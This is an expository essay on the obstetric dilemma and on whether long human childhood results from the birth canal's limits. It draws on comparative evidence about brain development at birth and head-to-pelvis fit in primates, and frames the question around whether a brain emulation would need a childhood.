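# The obstetric dilemma and whether long human childhood is a by-product of biological constraints

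## The claim that babies are born early and grow up slowly because of the pelvis

The obstetric dilemma is a hypothesis in biological anthropology about why human babies are born so helpless. Over the last few million years natural selection favored larger brains in human ancestors, and that meant newborns with larger heads. It also favored a pelvis suited to walking on two legs, and a pelvis of that kind leaves less room for the birth canal. On this hypothesis earlier birth was the compromise: the baby leaves the womb while its head still fits, and most of its brain growth happens afterwards. (Many papers write "obstetrical dilemma" for the same idea.)

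The idea can be stretched to explain why humans take close to two decades to reach adulthood, longer than any other ape. A baby born unfinished might simply need the time to catch up, in which case the shape of the pelvis would determine the length of childhood. That would matter for an emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and behave as that brain would. Nobody has built an emulation of a human brain, but one would never have to be born, so if the pelvis were the reason for childhood, perhaps an emulation would not need one.

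### The human timetable

Human pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks from conception, or 40 weeks as doctors count it, from the mother's last period. This is not short for an ape. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* gives the same 38 weeks for gorillas and orangutans, and 32 for chimpanzees.

Humans have more growing left to do at birth than other primates. Anthropologists usually measure this by brain proportion at birth, the size of the newborn's brain as a percentage of an adult's. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) gives published figures of 20% to 30% for humans, 35% to 40% for chimpanzees and more for other primates. The human brain keeps up its fetal pattern of growth for about a year after birth, and the soft gaps between the skull bones stay open until 18 months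 to two years of age (*Unique Aspects of Human Placentation*).

A newborn can see and hear but cannot sit, crawl or cling to its mother. Most children walk and say their first words at around one year, and speak in short sentences at two or three. Puberty usually begins between nine and fourteen, on average earlier in girls than in boys, and growth in height ends in the later teens. The brain is close to its adult size by the time a child starts school, but its wiring keeps changing into the twenties. All of these ages vary considerably between children. The whole schedule is slow compared with that of other apes, and humans take twice as long to reach many of the important markers of development.

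Two facts need explaining. Human infants are helpless, most of all in their first year, and children then grow slowly until the end of their teens or later. The obstetric dilemma was first proposed to explain the helplessness.

Biologists describe species as altricial or precocial depending on how developed their young are at birth. Altricial young are born immature, usually in large litters after a short pregnancy. A newborn mouse, for example, is naked, its eyes and ears are closed, and it can barely move. Precocial young are born well developed, singly or in small numbers, after a long pregnancy, and can soon move about. A lamb can stand within hours. Species fall along a range between these two extremes and can combine traits from both. Most primates are closer to the precocial end. Humans are too in most respects, with long pregnancies, single births, open eyes and large newborns, but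 human babies cannot move about by themselves and most of their brain growth happens after birth.

Researchers call this mixture secondary altriciality. It is "secondary" because altricial birth is the original condition of mammals, and humans have partly returned to it after earlier primates moved away from it. Frémondière, Haeusler and colleagues (2024) call this a "partial reversal" in *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation in Hominin Evolution*. Mice are born helpless because their ancestors always were, whereas human babies are born helpless even though their ancestors had fairly capable young.

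### From Portmann to Gould

The Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann developed the idea of secondary altriciality in a series of German articles in the 1940s. He compared human newborns with those of other apes and concluded that humans are born about a year too early. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) recount in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* that he regarded the baby as a fetus living outside the womb for that first year. He reckoned that a full-length human pregnancy would last about 21 months.

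The best-known early account of premature human birth, Portmann's, explained it by its benefits rather than by the constraints of the pelvis. Portmann thought that humans, as learning animals, need to leave the dark and unchallenging womb while they are still malleable, so that sights, sounds, smells and touches can shape them. He found the mechanical explanation crude.

The pelvic explanation came from anatomists. *Take it to the limit* traces its roots to the beginning of the 20th century, and *The Evolution of Difficult Childbirth and Helpless Hominin Infants* (Dunsworth and Eccleston, 2015) lists Adolph Schultz in 1949 and Wilton Krogman in 1951 among those who described it before it was called the obstetric dilemma. Schultz illustrated the problem with a stillborn hamadryas baboon beside the pelvis of its dead mother. The baby's head was much larger than the pelvic opening.

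Sherwood Washburn, an American physical anthropologist, named the obstetric dilemma. His article *Tools and Human Evolution*, published in Scientific American in September 1960, was mainly about how tool use had shaped the human body. He argued that upright walking had made the bony birth canal smaller and that, over the same period, the demands of tool use had selected for larger brains. He wrote that the solution was "delivery of the fetus at a much earlier stage of development", as quoted in Undark's *Of Evolution, Culture, and the Obstetrical Dilemma*. He also argued that because a mother holding a helpless infant moves slowly, she cared for the young while the men hunted.

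The weight of the upper body passes from the spine into the pelvis at the sacroiliac joints, at the back, and then through the hip joints to the legs. On the standard account, upright walking is more efficient when the sacroiliac joints are close to the hip joints. Shortening that distance also brings the back of the pelvis closer to the front, which narrows the canal the baby's head has to pass through.

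A year after Washburn, the anthropologist Ashley Montagu argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that human babies are born about a year before they are ready. He had reached Portmann's conclusion independently, but unlike Portmann, he attributed early birth mainly to the size of the head. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought the argument to a wide public in a mid-1970s essay that described human babies as embryos for roughly their first nine months outside the womb.

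Gould knew that the claim sounded absurd, because no other primate has a longer pregnancy than humans. He argued that the length of pregnancy should be judged against the rest of human life, which runs slowly. Human bones harden late, teeth come through late and people live long. By that measure nine months is short, and a proportionate pregnancy would last about a year and a half. As evidence he noted that the ends of a newborn's limb bones and its fingers are still cartilage, a stage that a macaque reaches in about its eighteenth week in the womb, some six weeks before birth. The human brain also keeps growing at a fetal rate after birth. Gould sided with Montagu against Portmann on why pregnancy had not lengthened too, saying he was confident that few women could give birth to a one-year-old.

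In Gould's view, natural selection had slowed human development as a whole, probably because a longer childhood gives more time for learning and ties children to their parents. He used the pelvis only to explain why pregnancy had not lengthened to match. He therefore saw long childhood as an adaptation rather than a result of early birth, a distinction that later retellings tend to lose.

The simpler story has spread more widely. Undark quotes a bestselling author of baby-care books who tells new parents that they had to "evict" their child after nine months because its brain was so big. *The Invention of Childhood, or Why It Hurts to Have a Baby*, an excerpt published by Scientific American, describes human babies as being born eleven months early by gorilla standards, and presents early birth as evolution's clever solution to the conflict between big heads and narrow hips.

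The term "obstetric dilemma" now has more than one meaning in the research literature. Dunsworth and Eccleston keep it for the evolutionary hypothesis, but they point out that anthropologists also use it as shorthand for the tight fit between head and pelvis, whatever the cause. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* uses it more broadly still, with upright walking as only one of several pressures on the shape of the pelvis. A writer who calls the dilemma real may mean only that the fit is tight, and may have no view on whether babies are born early because of it. Here the term always means the hypothesis, including its claim about early birth.

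### Artifacts of a limit, adaptations, and by-products that found a use

Whether childhood could be skipped depends on whether it is a constraint artifact, a trait that exists only because of a limit on the organism and does nothing useful itself. For example, someone who stoops to get through low doorways has no reason to keep stooping after moving to a house with higher ones.

An adaptation can look like a side effect. The Irish elk, an extinct giant deer, had antlers up to twelve feet across. Larger deer have disproportionately larger antlers, so for decades textbooks treated the elk's antlers as a side effect of selection for a big body, which would have produced them whether or not they were useful. Gould measured 79 skulls and confirmed the relationship, but he recognized that it didn't show whether the antlers were useful. Selection might just as well have favored the antlers, as a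 display of rank to other males, and produced the big body as a side effect. A deer that could grow large without huge antlers would have lost nothing if they were a side effect, but would have lost its rank and probably its mates if they were a display.

Some traits began as by-products and were put to use later. Biologists call them exaptations. Charles Darwin gave the example of the seams between the bones of a young mammal's skull, which let the head give a little during birth. Young birds and reptiles have these seams too, although they only have to climb out of a broken egg. Darwin concluded that the seams arose from the way skulls grow and that mammals made use of them afterwards. Although the seams did not originate as an adaptation to birth, a mammal without them would have trouble being born.

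Long human childhood might be only a side effect of fitting babies through the birth canal. Natural selection might instead have lengthened it because slow growth and long learning are useful, as Gould thought. Or the pelvis might have forced earlier birth, and the brain then came to benefit from growing among people and things instead of in the womb. Gómez-Robles and colleagues allow for this last possibility. They write that whatever first made human newborns immature, the opportunity for the brain to grow and mature outside the womb may have proved an advantage in itself. In that case, the pelvis would explain why babies came to be born early, but this would be a poor guide to what people can do without now, because a trait's origin and its present use are separate questions.

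### The argument in four premises

The case for treating childhood as dispensable can be written out like this:

1. Humans are born earlier in their development than they otherwise would be.
2. The birth canal is the reason.
3. Long childhood follows from early birth.
4. What exists only because of a limit can be dropped without loss once the limit is gone.

Together, these four premises imply that a mind whose history was not shaped by a pelvis can skip growing up. No author discussed above held all four. Portmann held that humans are born early but rejected the pelvic explanation. Gould accepted that humans are born early because of the birth canal, but he attributed long childhood to a separate cause.

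The claim that human babies are born early depends on a standard of comparison. Portmann used the condition of newborn apes, and Gould used the general pace of human growth. Another method is to predict the length of pregnancy from body and brain size across primates. Burkart and colleagues report that the answers range from about two months early to a full year early.

Washburn named the idea that babies are born early and grow up slowly because of the birth canal, though its roots are decades older than his article. The main rival explanation, the energetic-limit hypothesis, is that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can sustain. Someone who prefers this explanation could still make the rest of the argument, replacing the mother's pelvis with her metabolism, because an emulation depends on neither.

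Fewer people explicitly defend the step from early birth to long childhood. Frémondière and colleagues come closest. They studied reconstructed pelvises of australopithecines, small-brained relatives of humans who walked upright in Africa between four and two million years ago, and inferred that births were already tight enough to require immature newborns. Those infants would then have needed a prolonged period of brain growth after birth, which would have brought with it some features of the modern human life course. This is the order of causes the argument requires, from tight birth to early birth to slow growth outside the womb. To support the conclusion about emulations, though, the premise has to cover the whole of childhood up to adulthood, and early birth has to be the only thing that keeps childhood long, because any second cause of slow growth would remain after the birth canal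 was removed.

The remaining premise, about dropping what a limit has imposed, concerns what one may infer about a trait's value from the reason it exists, not human evolution itself. The word "only" restricts the premise to constraint artifacts, so it does not apply to a by-product that has since acquired a use, even if a limit fully explains how that by-product arose.

An emulation fully meets the condition that the pelvic limit be absent. It has no birth canal to pass through and no skull that must stay small until birth, whether it starts from a scan of an adult or as a model of an infant's brain. An engineer could in principle give it a brain of any size at any stage of development. This is why the argument is about emulations. Human children can't avoid the limit set by the pelvis, so people rarely ask what childhood would be worth without it.

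## Are human newborns born too early?

The first premise of the argument is that humans are born earlier in their development than they otherwise would be. One problem with this premise is that "early" can mean that pregnancy is short for the size of the body, that the newborn's brain is small compared with an adult's, or that the brain is at an early stage of its development. Humans are born early in some of these senses but not in others.

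### The length of pregnancy

Larger mammals generally have longer pregnancies, so a species' pregnancy length can be roughly predicted from the weight of its females. By that standard, human babies are not born early. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends a broad version of the dilemma, but accepts that human pregnancy is about as long as expected for a primate of human size, and that the newborn's body and brain are as large as expected or larger. In the data that Gómez-Robles and colleagues collected, a human newborn weighs 6.0% of its mother's weight, compared with 4.8% for bonobos, 4.3% for orangutans, 3.9% for chimpanzees and 2.3% for gorillas. If humans gave birth early, one would not expect their newborns to be the heaviest relative to their mothers.

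Body size may be the wrong standard, though. *An Evolutionary Genomic Approach to Identify Genes Involved in Human Birth Timing* reanalyzed older measurements and found that monkeys and apes have longer pregnancies than other mammals whose newborns weigh the same, but pregnancies of about the same length as other mammals whose brains weigh the same. This suggests that pregnancy length depends on brain size rather than body size. Humans have by far the largest brains of any primate, so by this standard their pregnancies look short. Burkart and colleagues cite a model that predicts pregnancy length from a female's brain and body size, whether her species lives in trees or on the ground, whether it is active by day or by night, and whether it is an ape. The model predicts 11 months for humans, two more than the actual nine.

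Neither standard implies that human pregnancy got shorter. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimate that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a pregnancy of about 245 days, compared with 275 days for humans in their data. If humans are born early, it is because pregnancy lengthened less than something else did.

### A small share of a large brain

Most claims that humans are born prematurely rest on the proportion of adult brain size present at birth. Gómez-Robles and colleagues compared this proportion across 140 species of placental mammals, including 44 primates. Most primates are born with between a quarter and three-quarters of their adult brain size, as are most species in the group that includes cattle, pigs and whales. Both groups average between 40% and 50%, while rodents and carnivores average about 25%. Humans are born with just under 25%, the lowest value among the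 primates but close to the rodent average.

To see how unusual this change was, they estimated the values that ancestral species had at each fork in the mammal family tree. They then divided the change along each branch by the amount expected from chance alone over the same number of generations. A ratio well above 1 suggests strong selection. The human branch changed toward a low brain proportion faster than any other branch in the sample. Some mammals have lower proportions than humans, but so do their close relatives, whereas humans evolved from a group whose newborns have much higher proportions.

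Human newborns' brains are a small proportion of adult size because the adult brain is large, not because the newborn brain is small. Newborn brain size increased on the human branch, with a ratio of 1.59, and pregnancy got longer, with a ratio of 1.66. Both are close to what chance would produce. When Gómez-Robles and colleagues plotted newborn against adult brain size for all the primates, humans fell well off the line because their adult brains were larger than expected. Newborn and adult body size kept to the usual primate relationship. Of the outliers the team examined, only humans depart from the pattern in the brain alone. Bears and wild boar also have unusual brain proportions for their groups, but their newborns' bodies are unusual too.

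An adult chimpanzee's brain weighs roughly 380 grams, and a newborn's weighs about 40% of that, or 150 grams. An adult human's brain weighs about 1,300 grams, and a newborn's weighs about a quarter of that, or 325 grams. The human newborn therefore has about twice as much brain as the chimpanzee newborn, and not much less than an adult chimpanzee. If adult human brains weighed 800 grams, the same baby would be born with about 40% of its adult brain size, and nobody would call it premature because of its relative brain size.

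Gómez-Robles and colleagues used the measure because of its place in the history of the debate, but they acknowledge its faults. Selection does not act on a percentage as such, and percentages magnify measurement error. The newborn and adult figures also come from different animals, often from different publications.

### Putting brains on a common scale

A better test would compare how far along the brain is at birth in different species. This is possible because mammal brains go through many of the same steps in nearly the same order, though at very different speeds. *Modeling Transformations of Neurodevelopmental Sequences across Mammalian Species* (Workman, Charvet and colleagues, 2013) built an "event scale" from published dates for 271 of these steps in 18 species. The steps include the production of particular kinds of neurons, the growth of nerve tracts, the opening of the eyes and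 early movements. Most species lacked dates for most steps, leaving 1,010 dates out of a possible 4,878.

They constructed the scale as follows:

1. Count each date in days from conception and take its logarithm, so that fast and slow species can share one graph.
2. Give every event a score, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. The score is the same in all species.
3. For each species, draw a straight line that converts scores into dates. The starting height of the line reflects when brain development gets going, and its slope reflects how slowly it proceeds.
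4. Adjust all the scores and all the lines together until the predicted dates come as close as possible to the known ones.
5. Find the point on a species' line that matches its date of birth. The score at that point is the stage at which the species is born.

The 271 events do not include birth, because its place in the sequence differs so much between species. The first event on the scale falls around day 9 in a mouse and day 24 in a human. The last falls around day 57 in a mouse and day 979 in a human, when a child is nearly two years old. The gap between a fast species and a slow one therefore widens as development goes on. The correlation between predicted and known dates is 0.99, and it is still 0.98 when each date is left out of the data used to predict it.

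On this scale, humans are very different from the classic altricial species. A newborn mouse is still producing the neurons of its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, whereas a human finishes producing them about 90 days before birth.

The original 18 species included no great apes besides humans. To extend the scale to them, Gómez-Robles and colleagues used two relationships that Workman's team had found in their data. The starting height of a species' line depends on the length of its pregnancy, and the slope depends on the weight of its adult brain. With natural logarithms, days and grams, the equations are:

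- log(day of event) = start + slope × score
- start = 1.241 + 0.368 × log(length of pregnancy)
- slope = 1.474 + 0.257 × log(adult brain weight)

Setting the day of the event equal to the length of pregnancy and solving for the score gives the stage at birth. A human pregnancy of 275 days gives a start of 3.31, and a brain of about 1,300 grams gives a slope of 3.32. The logarithm of 275 is 5.62, so the score is (5.62 − 3.31) ÷ 3.32, or about 0.70. Gómez-Robles and colleagues report 0.695 for humans and between 0.728 and 0.756 for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, so human babies are born with slightly less developed brains than other apes.

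In the equations, the difference comes from two opposing effects. The longer human pregnancy pushes birth later in the sequence, but the larger human brain slows the whole sequence down, which more than cancels this out. With a chimpanzee-sized brain and the same 275 days in the womb, a human baby would be born at about 0.77, further along than any of the apes. With a human-sized brain and a chimpanzee's pregnancy of 227 days, it would be born at about 0.66.

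### What moved across birth

Gómez-Robles and colleagues then applied the equations to extinct hominins, the species more closely related to humans than to chimpanzees. Of the 215 events that concern the brain itself, all but 13 fall on the same side of birth in every hominin species, from the earliest to people today. The 13 exceptions, about 6% of the total, have scores between 0.675 and 0.770. Twelve are the onset of myelination in some part of the brain, when cells begin to wrap nerve fibers in a fatty sheath that speeds up their signals. The other is the start of a sensitive period for vision, during which what the eyes see has an especially strong effect on the brain's wiring.

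Even this small number overstates the difference between people and living apes. Six of the 13 events have scores below 0.695, so on average they still begin shortly before birth in humans today. Only five fall between the human and chimpanzee scores: the onset of myelination in the hippocampus, the striatum, the main body of the corpus callosum (which joins the two halves of the brain), and two smaller tracts. The formation of connections between neurons, which may matter more for learning, appears to fall on the same side of birth in both species.

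A handful of events could still have large effects. Gómez-Robles and colleagues point out that experience influences myelination, so sights and sounds may affect how fibers acquire their sheaths if the process starts after birth. They suggest this as a topic for future research, and their data don't measure how much it matters.

### How far to trust the ape scores

The scores for great apes are calculated rather than observed, using pregnancy length, adult brain weight and relationships that Workman and colleagues derived from other mammals. Six of their 18 species were marsupials, and the only primates were humans and macaques. Among the 12 placental mammals, brain weight correlated strongly with the slope, at 0.89. Because the equations contain this relationship, they will give any large-brained species a slow developmental schedule, so they cannot serve as separate evidence that a large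 brain slowed human development.

Matching the apes' average stage at birth would lengthen human pregnancy by about 17%, which is less than twice the model's typical error of about 10% in dating an event. Human dates also account for 76 of the model's 100 least certain predictions. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, because Workman and colleagues also found that humans are born at an earlier stage than macaques, and for that comparison they had dated events from both species.

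Nobody knows how long pregnancy lasted in extinct species, so the account of them needs a further assumption. Gómez-Robles and colleagues first estimated the length of pregnancy from newborn body weight and growth rates, but the results were implausible, ranging from 168 days for *Ardipithecus ramidus*, a hominin older than the australopithecines, to 313 for Neanderthals. They then rescaled the estimates to between 245 and 275 days. This is reasonable because pregnancy length varies little among living apes, but it means there are only rough dates for when particular events moved from one side of birth to the other.

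A later version of the event scale does include observations of apes. In *Transcription, structure, and organoids translate time across the lifespan*, Charvet, Ofori and colleagues (2023) aligned ages across humans and other primates using 573 time points from anatomy, behavior and gene activity. In this alignment, humans and great apes are about equally mature around birth, but humans then mature more slowly, so a person in their mid-thirties corresponds to a chimpanzee in its mid-twenties.

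Charvet and colleagues checked the result around birth using scans and gene activity. The scans showed that newborn chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have wide soft gaps between their skull bones, much like those of newborn humans. Gene activity in the frontal cortex of two chimpanzees, each at most a day old, most resembled that of humans aged about one year. Charvet and colleagues take this as confirmation that the two species are at a similar stage within their first year, but a follower of Portmann could take it as confirmation that humans are born a year early. Two chimpanzees are too few to support either reading strongly. Still, this is the only direct comparison of brain tissue here, and it does not show newborns of the two species at the same point in development.

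They also counted how many wrist bones had begun to harden, which bears on Gould's point about the unfinished skeleton of the human newborn. Apes tended to have more hardened wrist bones at birth, but among 17 individuals the difference was not statistically significant. A large difference appeared later, with orangutans reaching the adult number at about a year and a half, chimpanzees at nearly five and humans at about eleven.

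*Translating time* (Charvet, de Sousa and Vassilopoulos, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the first premise, that human newborns are born too early. If evolution had moved birth forward in the human lineage, birth should come earlier relative to other developmental events in humans than in apes. The paper finds no such shift relative to either chimpanzees or gorillas. Its method is weakened by relying partly on estimated dates for events that nobody has observed. Still, the calculated scores and the observed time points both indicate that any shortfall in human development at birth is small.

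### Why the missing months range from two to twelve

If human babies are born early, how long would a full pregnancy be? Estimates differ by nearly a year because each one matches human newborns to newborn apes on a different feature. The last column gives the ratio of evolutionary change to the change expected by chance, which Gómez-Robles and colleagues calculated for each length.

| What the human newborn would have to match | Length of pregnancy | Change relative to chance |
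|---|---|---|
| Nothing (actual pregnancy) | about 9 months | 1.66 |
| The stage of brain development of other apes at birth | 10.7 months (321 days) | 3.5 |
| A chimpanzee's brain proportion, 40% | about 16 months | 8.02 |
| The newborn ape's general condition, as Portmann judged it | 21 months | 9.88 |

The second row shows when the human brain reaches the point in its own sequence at which other apes are born, which is only about six or seven weeks after the usual date of birth. This calculation keeps the start of the human line where it is now. In the equations, however, a longer pregnancy also delays the start, and allowing for this raises the answer to a pregnancy of roughly 350 days. That would still be less than a year, and close to the 11 months that the model cited by Burkart and colleagues predicts from different data.

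The standard in the third row requires a much longer pregnancy because it compares the baby with the adult it will become. With the round figures used above, the newborn's brain would have to grow from 325 grams to 520. Most of the extra seven months is due to the unusually large size of the adult human brain, regardless of how developed the baby's brain is. Portmann's figure is even larger because he compared the newborn's whole condition. Any standard that requires a baby to move around on its own will give a similar figure to his, since most children walk at around one year.

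Stage of development is the right thing to match when judging whether the brain is unfinished at birth, and brain proportion is a poor stand-in for it. Gómez-Robles and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two across all the mammals in their sample, but the correlation among primates was weaker and not statistically significant. Frémondière and colleagues infer that australopithecines had helpless newborns partly from a brain proportion of 25% to 28%, but among primates such a figure is weak evidence of how mature a newborn is.

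Gómez-Robles and colleagues also use the ratios in the last column to argue that humans could not have evolved a pregnancy of 16 or 21 months. In their data, the ratios for pregnancy length in primates range from −1.18 to 2.05, where negative values mean that pregnancy became shorter. Even the ratio for a 10.7-month pregnancy would be outside that range, though within the range for mammals generally. Pregnancies of 16 or 21 months would require faster change than occurred on any branch of the mammal tree.

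This is a good reason not to treat 21 months as the natural length of human pregnancy, but a weaker reason to think that nothing limits its length. Pregnancy length can change substantially over evolutionary time. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* reports 52 marked shifts among placental mammals, with seals and whales separately evolving longer pregnancies. If the birth canal or the energy a mother can supply prevented primates from evolving longer pregnancies too, we would expect primate pregnancy lengths to stay within narrow limits.

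For the same reason, a normal length of pregnancy does not refute the obstetric dilemma, as *There is an obstetrical dilemma* also argues. The first premise holds only in a modest form. Human brain development slowed as the adult brain grew, but pregnancy did not lengthen enough to keep pace, so babies are now born perhaps two months before they reach the stage at which other apes are born. Gould made the same kind of claim, but with a much larger figure.

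### Human and chimpanzee newborns

Newborn chimpanzees are less capable than people commonly imagine, which is part of why two months seems too little to explain the contrast between them and helpless human babies. Gómez-Robles and colleagues describe a comparison that used the Neonatal Behavioural Assessment Scale, a standard examination for human babies that covers attention, arousal, movement and coping. During their first 30 days, captive chimpanzees differed significantly from humans on only one of 25 traits, muscle tone.

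The difference in muscle tone may have little to do with maturity, since adult humans are also much weaker than adult apes. The comparison is limited because the test was designed for humans and the chimpanzees lived in captivity. Gómez-Robles and colleagues call for more comparable data on the first weeks of life.

In the following months, humans and chimpanzees differ mainly in large movements. Chimpanzees sit, stand, walk and climb sooner. Fine control of the hands and social behavior develop at a similar pace in both, especially after adjusting for the longer human lifespan. Human newborns' senses are well advanced, and hearing works from about the start of the third trimester. Charvet, de Sousa and Vassilopoulos find that in some respects a human baby's maturity at birth is closer to a lamb's than to a mouse's.

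Brain growth supports the same conclusion. In altricial species the brain grows fastest after birth, and in precocial species before it. Human brains follow the precocial pattern, according to earlier work that Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite, but humans are born closer to the peak in growth than other precocial species are. The fast growth after birth that Gould took as a sign of prematurity therefore reflects how close birth is to this peak, and is compatible with a newborn human's brain being only slightly less developed than a newborn ape's.

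Human infants are still more dependent than young apes. A young ape rides on its mother while she looks for food, but a human mother has to carry her baby, put it down or hand it to someone else. Burkart and colleagues argue that mothers could not have raised such infants without regular help from others. Some researchers think that watching and listening before they have to act gives infants a broad model of the world to build on later. But slow motor development is only weak evidence of early birth, because brain size accurately predicts the age at which young mammals, including humans, begin to walk. If a large brain determines when a child first walks, a longer pregnancy would not make that happen any sooner and would only mean that the child spent more of the time before walking in the womb.

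## How tight human birth is compared with other species

The argument's second premise is that babies are born early because of the birth canal. This can be true only if the newborn's head fits so closely that a somewhat larger one would often get stuck. The obstetric dilemma also requires that the fit is tight because humans walk upright. Anthropologists examine both points by comparing cephalopelvic fit (the size of the newborn's head relative to the space in the mother's birth canal) across living species and fossils.

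### How a human baby gets through

The bony birth canal has an inlet at the top, a middle section, and an outlet at the bottom. *Obstructed Labor, Evolution, and Health Disparities* describes the human canal as a bent cylinder and that of other primates as shorter and more like a ring. The human inlet is wider from side to side than from front to back, and a baby's head is longer than it is wide. The head therefore usually enters facing sideways or at an angle, with the chin tucked in so that the back of the head leads. Lower down, the canal has more room from front to back, so the baby has to turn, usually until it faces its mother's back.

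The mother's pelvic floor muscles do much of the work of turning the baby's head during birth. Frémondière, Thollon and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic finite-element simulations reveal early origin of complex human birth pattern*, describe the pelvic floor as a funnel with a long front-to-back opening at the bottom and sloping sides that steer the head into line with that opening. When they simulated an average modern birth with bones alone, the head turned 45 degrees the wrong way and reached the outlet facing sideways. A fossil pelvis can therefore help researchers work out whether a baby's head would have fitted, but not how the baby turned.

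The birth canal can widen more at the outlet than at the inlet. The inlet is almost rigid because the joint at the front of the pelvis widens by only about 3 millimeters toward the end of pregnancy. The sacrum, the fused vertebrae at the back of the pelvis, can tip backward and add one or two centimeters to the outlet, which averages about ten. Squatting or kneeling makes more room in the middle of the canal and at the outlet but slightly less at the inlet. A head too big for the inlet is therefore the hardest problem to solve without surgery.

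### What Schultz's diagram got wrong

In the 1940s Adolph Schultz compared the pelvic inlets and newborn heads of several primates. A diagram based on his measurements, still printed in textbooks, shows each head as a solid oval inside the open oval of the inlet. The human head nearly fills the space, while the heads of chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have plenty of room. Schultz noted that some monkeys had a tight fit too, but later researchers mostly concluded from his work that human birth was uniquely difficult.

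Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, point out that Schultz's diagram applies human measurements to other animals. Schultz measured the inlet from the top of the pubic bones to the top of the sacrum, as obstetricians do. In women this is a real bottleneck. In other primates the sacrum sits higher, so the same line slants upward and overstates the space. Schultz also measured each head as if the top came first. Human babies usually lead with the back of the head, and other primates often lead with the face. Both positions present a smaller cross-section.

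Torres-Tamayo's team took new measurements from scans of 130 adult females of 29 primate species. On each pelvis, they marked the rim of the inlet and the point on the sacrum, close to the level of the rim, that left the least room from front to back. For each species, they calculated the largest ellipse that fits inside the average outline formed by these marks. They drew a second ellipse for the newborn's head, using its breadth and height as it is usually positioned at birth. They measured fit by dividing the area of the head by the area of the inlet, so a ratio above 1 means the head is larger than the opening.

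The new method made the inlets of the other primates 11% smaller on average and left the human inlet unchanged. It also made the heads 23.6% smaller on average. The great apes still had ample room, as in Schultz's diagram, and humans had the tightest fit of any living ape. The diagram had left out most other primates. Macaques, mandrills and geladas also have tight fits, and bushbabies and squirrel monkeys have far tighter fits than humans. The ratio is 1.92 for squirrel monkeys and 1.87 for cotton-top tamarins, another small South American monkey.

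Much of this variation follows body size. On logarithmic scales, the ratio falls as the mother's weight rises, with a slope of −0.247, so a species ten times heavier than another tends to have a ratio about 43% lower. The main reason is that small primates have disproportionately small inlets. Their newborns' heads are also slightly larger for the mother's size, but that trend was not statistically significant.

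By this rule, humans should have easy births because they are large primates. Their fit is tighter than their weight predicts because the newborn's head is large and the inlet is small. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues think the small inlet probably reflects upright walking. This result supports part of the obstetric dilemma, although the paper's title stresses that humans are not unique. A species can have a tight fit without walking upright, but upright walking may well be why an ape of human size has one.

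The ratios for individual species are rough because the team had only 40 newborns for 29 species. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous birth. Japanese macaques have a fairly tight fit, yet no mother died in childbirth in a semi-free-ranging population that researchers followed for 27 years.

### The dispute over chimpanzees

Two years earlier, in *Gradual exacerbation of obstetric constraints during hominoid evolution*, Webb, Fornai and colleagues (2024) had concluded that chimpanzees have a tight fit too. They simulated chimpanzee and human births in three dimensions and measured the average distance between the head and the surrounding bone, allowing for soft tissue. The middle of the chimpanzee canal was about as tight as the human one, and the outlet was even narrower. Female chimpanzees also have larger canals than males despite their smaller bodies. Anthropologists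 have usually explained the same difference in humans as an adaptation to difficult birth.

The disagreement is mostly about where to measure. Webb's team measured low in the canal, near the end of the sacrum, where the bones come closest together. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues chose the inlet because the lower sacrum may move out of the way during labor. They say that comparable measurements of this movement are lacking for other primates. If a chimpanzee's sacrum moves as much as a woman's, some of the tightness Webb's team found would disappear during labor. If it hardly moves, chimpanzee births are tighter than the inlet suggests, and upright walking would be less necessary as an explanation for a tight fit in humans.

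Webb and colleagues still think upright walking contributed, and they propose that birth became harder in stages. As apes evolved larger bodies, the joint at the front of the pelvis stiffened and could no longer open much during birth. Upright walking later shortened the hip bones and twisted the birth canal, which forced the baby to turn. According to *Birth*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, the canal's twisted shape, rather than its narrowness, is likely the main cause of difficult human births.

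Evidence from hospital births suggests that narrowness contributes more to difficult births than curvature does. A 2024 study of 131 births in Marseille by Frémondière and colleagues found that the best pelvic predictor of a caesarean section was an inlet that was short from front to back. The curvature of the canal contributed only moderately. However, every woman has a curved canal, so differences between women cannot show how much the curve makes birth harder for humans as a species.

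In *Explanations of the obstetric dilemma*, a reply to Webb's team, McCoy, Kotler and colleagues accept that the squeeze is comparable in humans and chimpanzees. They infer that it cannot explain why chimpanzees tend to have quicker and less complicated births. They think much of the danger of human pregnancy comes from a conflict between mother and fetus over resources, which affects the mother's blood pressure and bleeding. Hemorrhage causes 27.1% of maternal deaths worldwide and high blood pressure another 14.0%. Whether or not they are right about the conflict, so many deaths have these two causes that the number of women who die in childbirth is a poor guide to how tightly babies' heads fit.

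### Difficult births in other mammals

Difficult birth is common well beyond the primates. In *Humans are not unique*, Grunstra (2026) reviewed records of dystocia, which is labor that is abnormally slow or needs assistance. She found it in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, and in wild animals in eight of those. There are no records for the other three orders (hyraxes, colugos and armadillos), and she thinks this is probably because few people have looked.

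Serious complications affect up to 3% of births in the wild populations for which she found figures, and probably more, since observers miss many of them. In one colony of wild fur seals, difficult births accounted for 16% of adult female deaths during the breeding season. Among pronghorns, a North American hoofed mammal, a fetus that was too large or in the wrong position accounted for 7% to 13% of adult female deaths. In three hunter-gatherer societies, the Agta, Hiwi and Hadza, childbirth accounts for 10% to 15% of adult female deaths.

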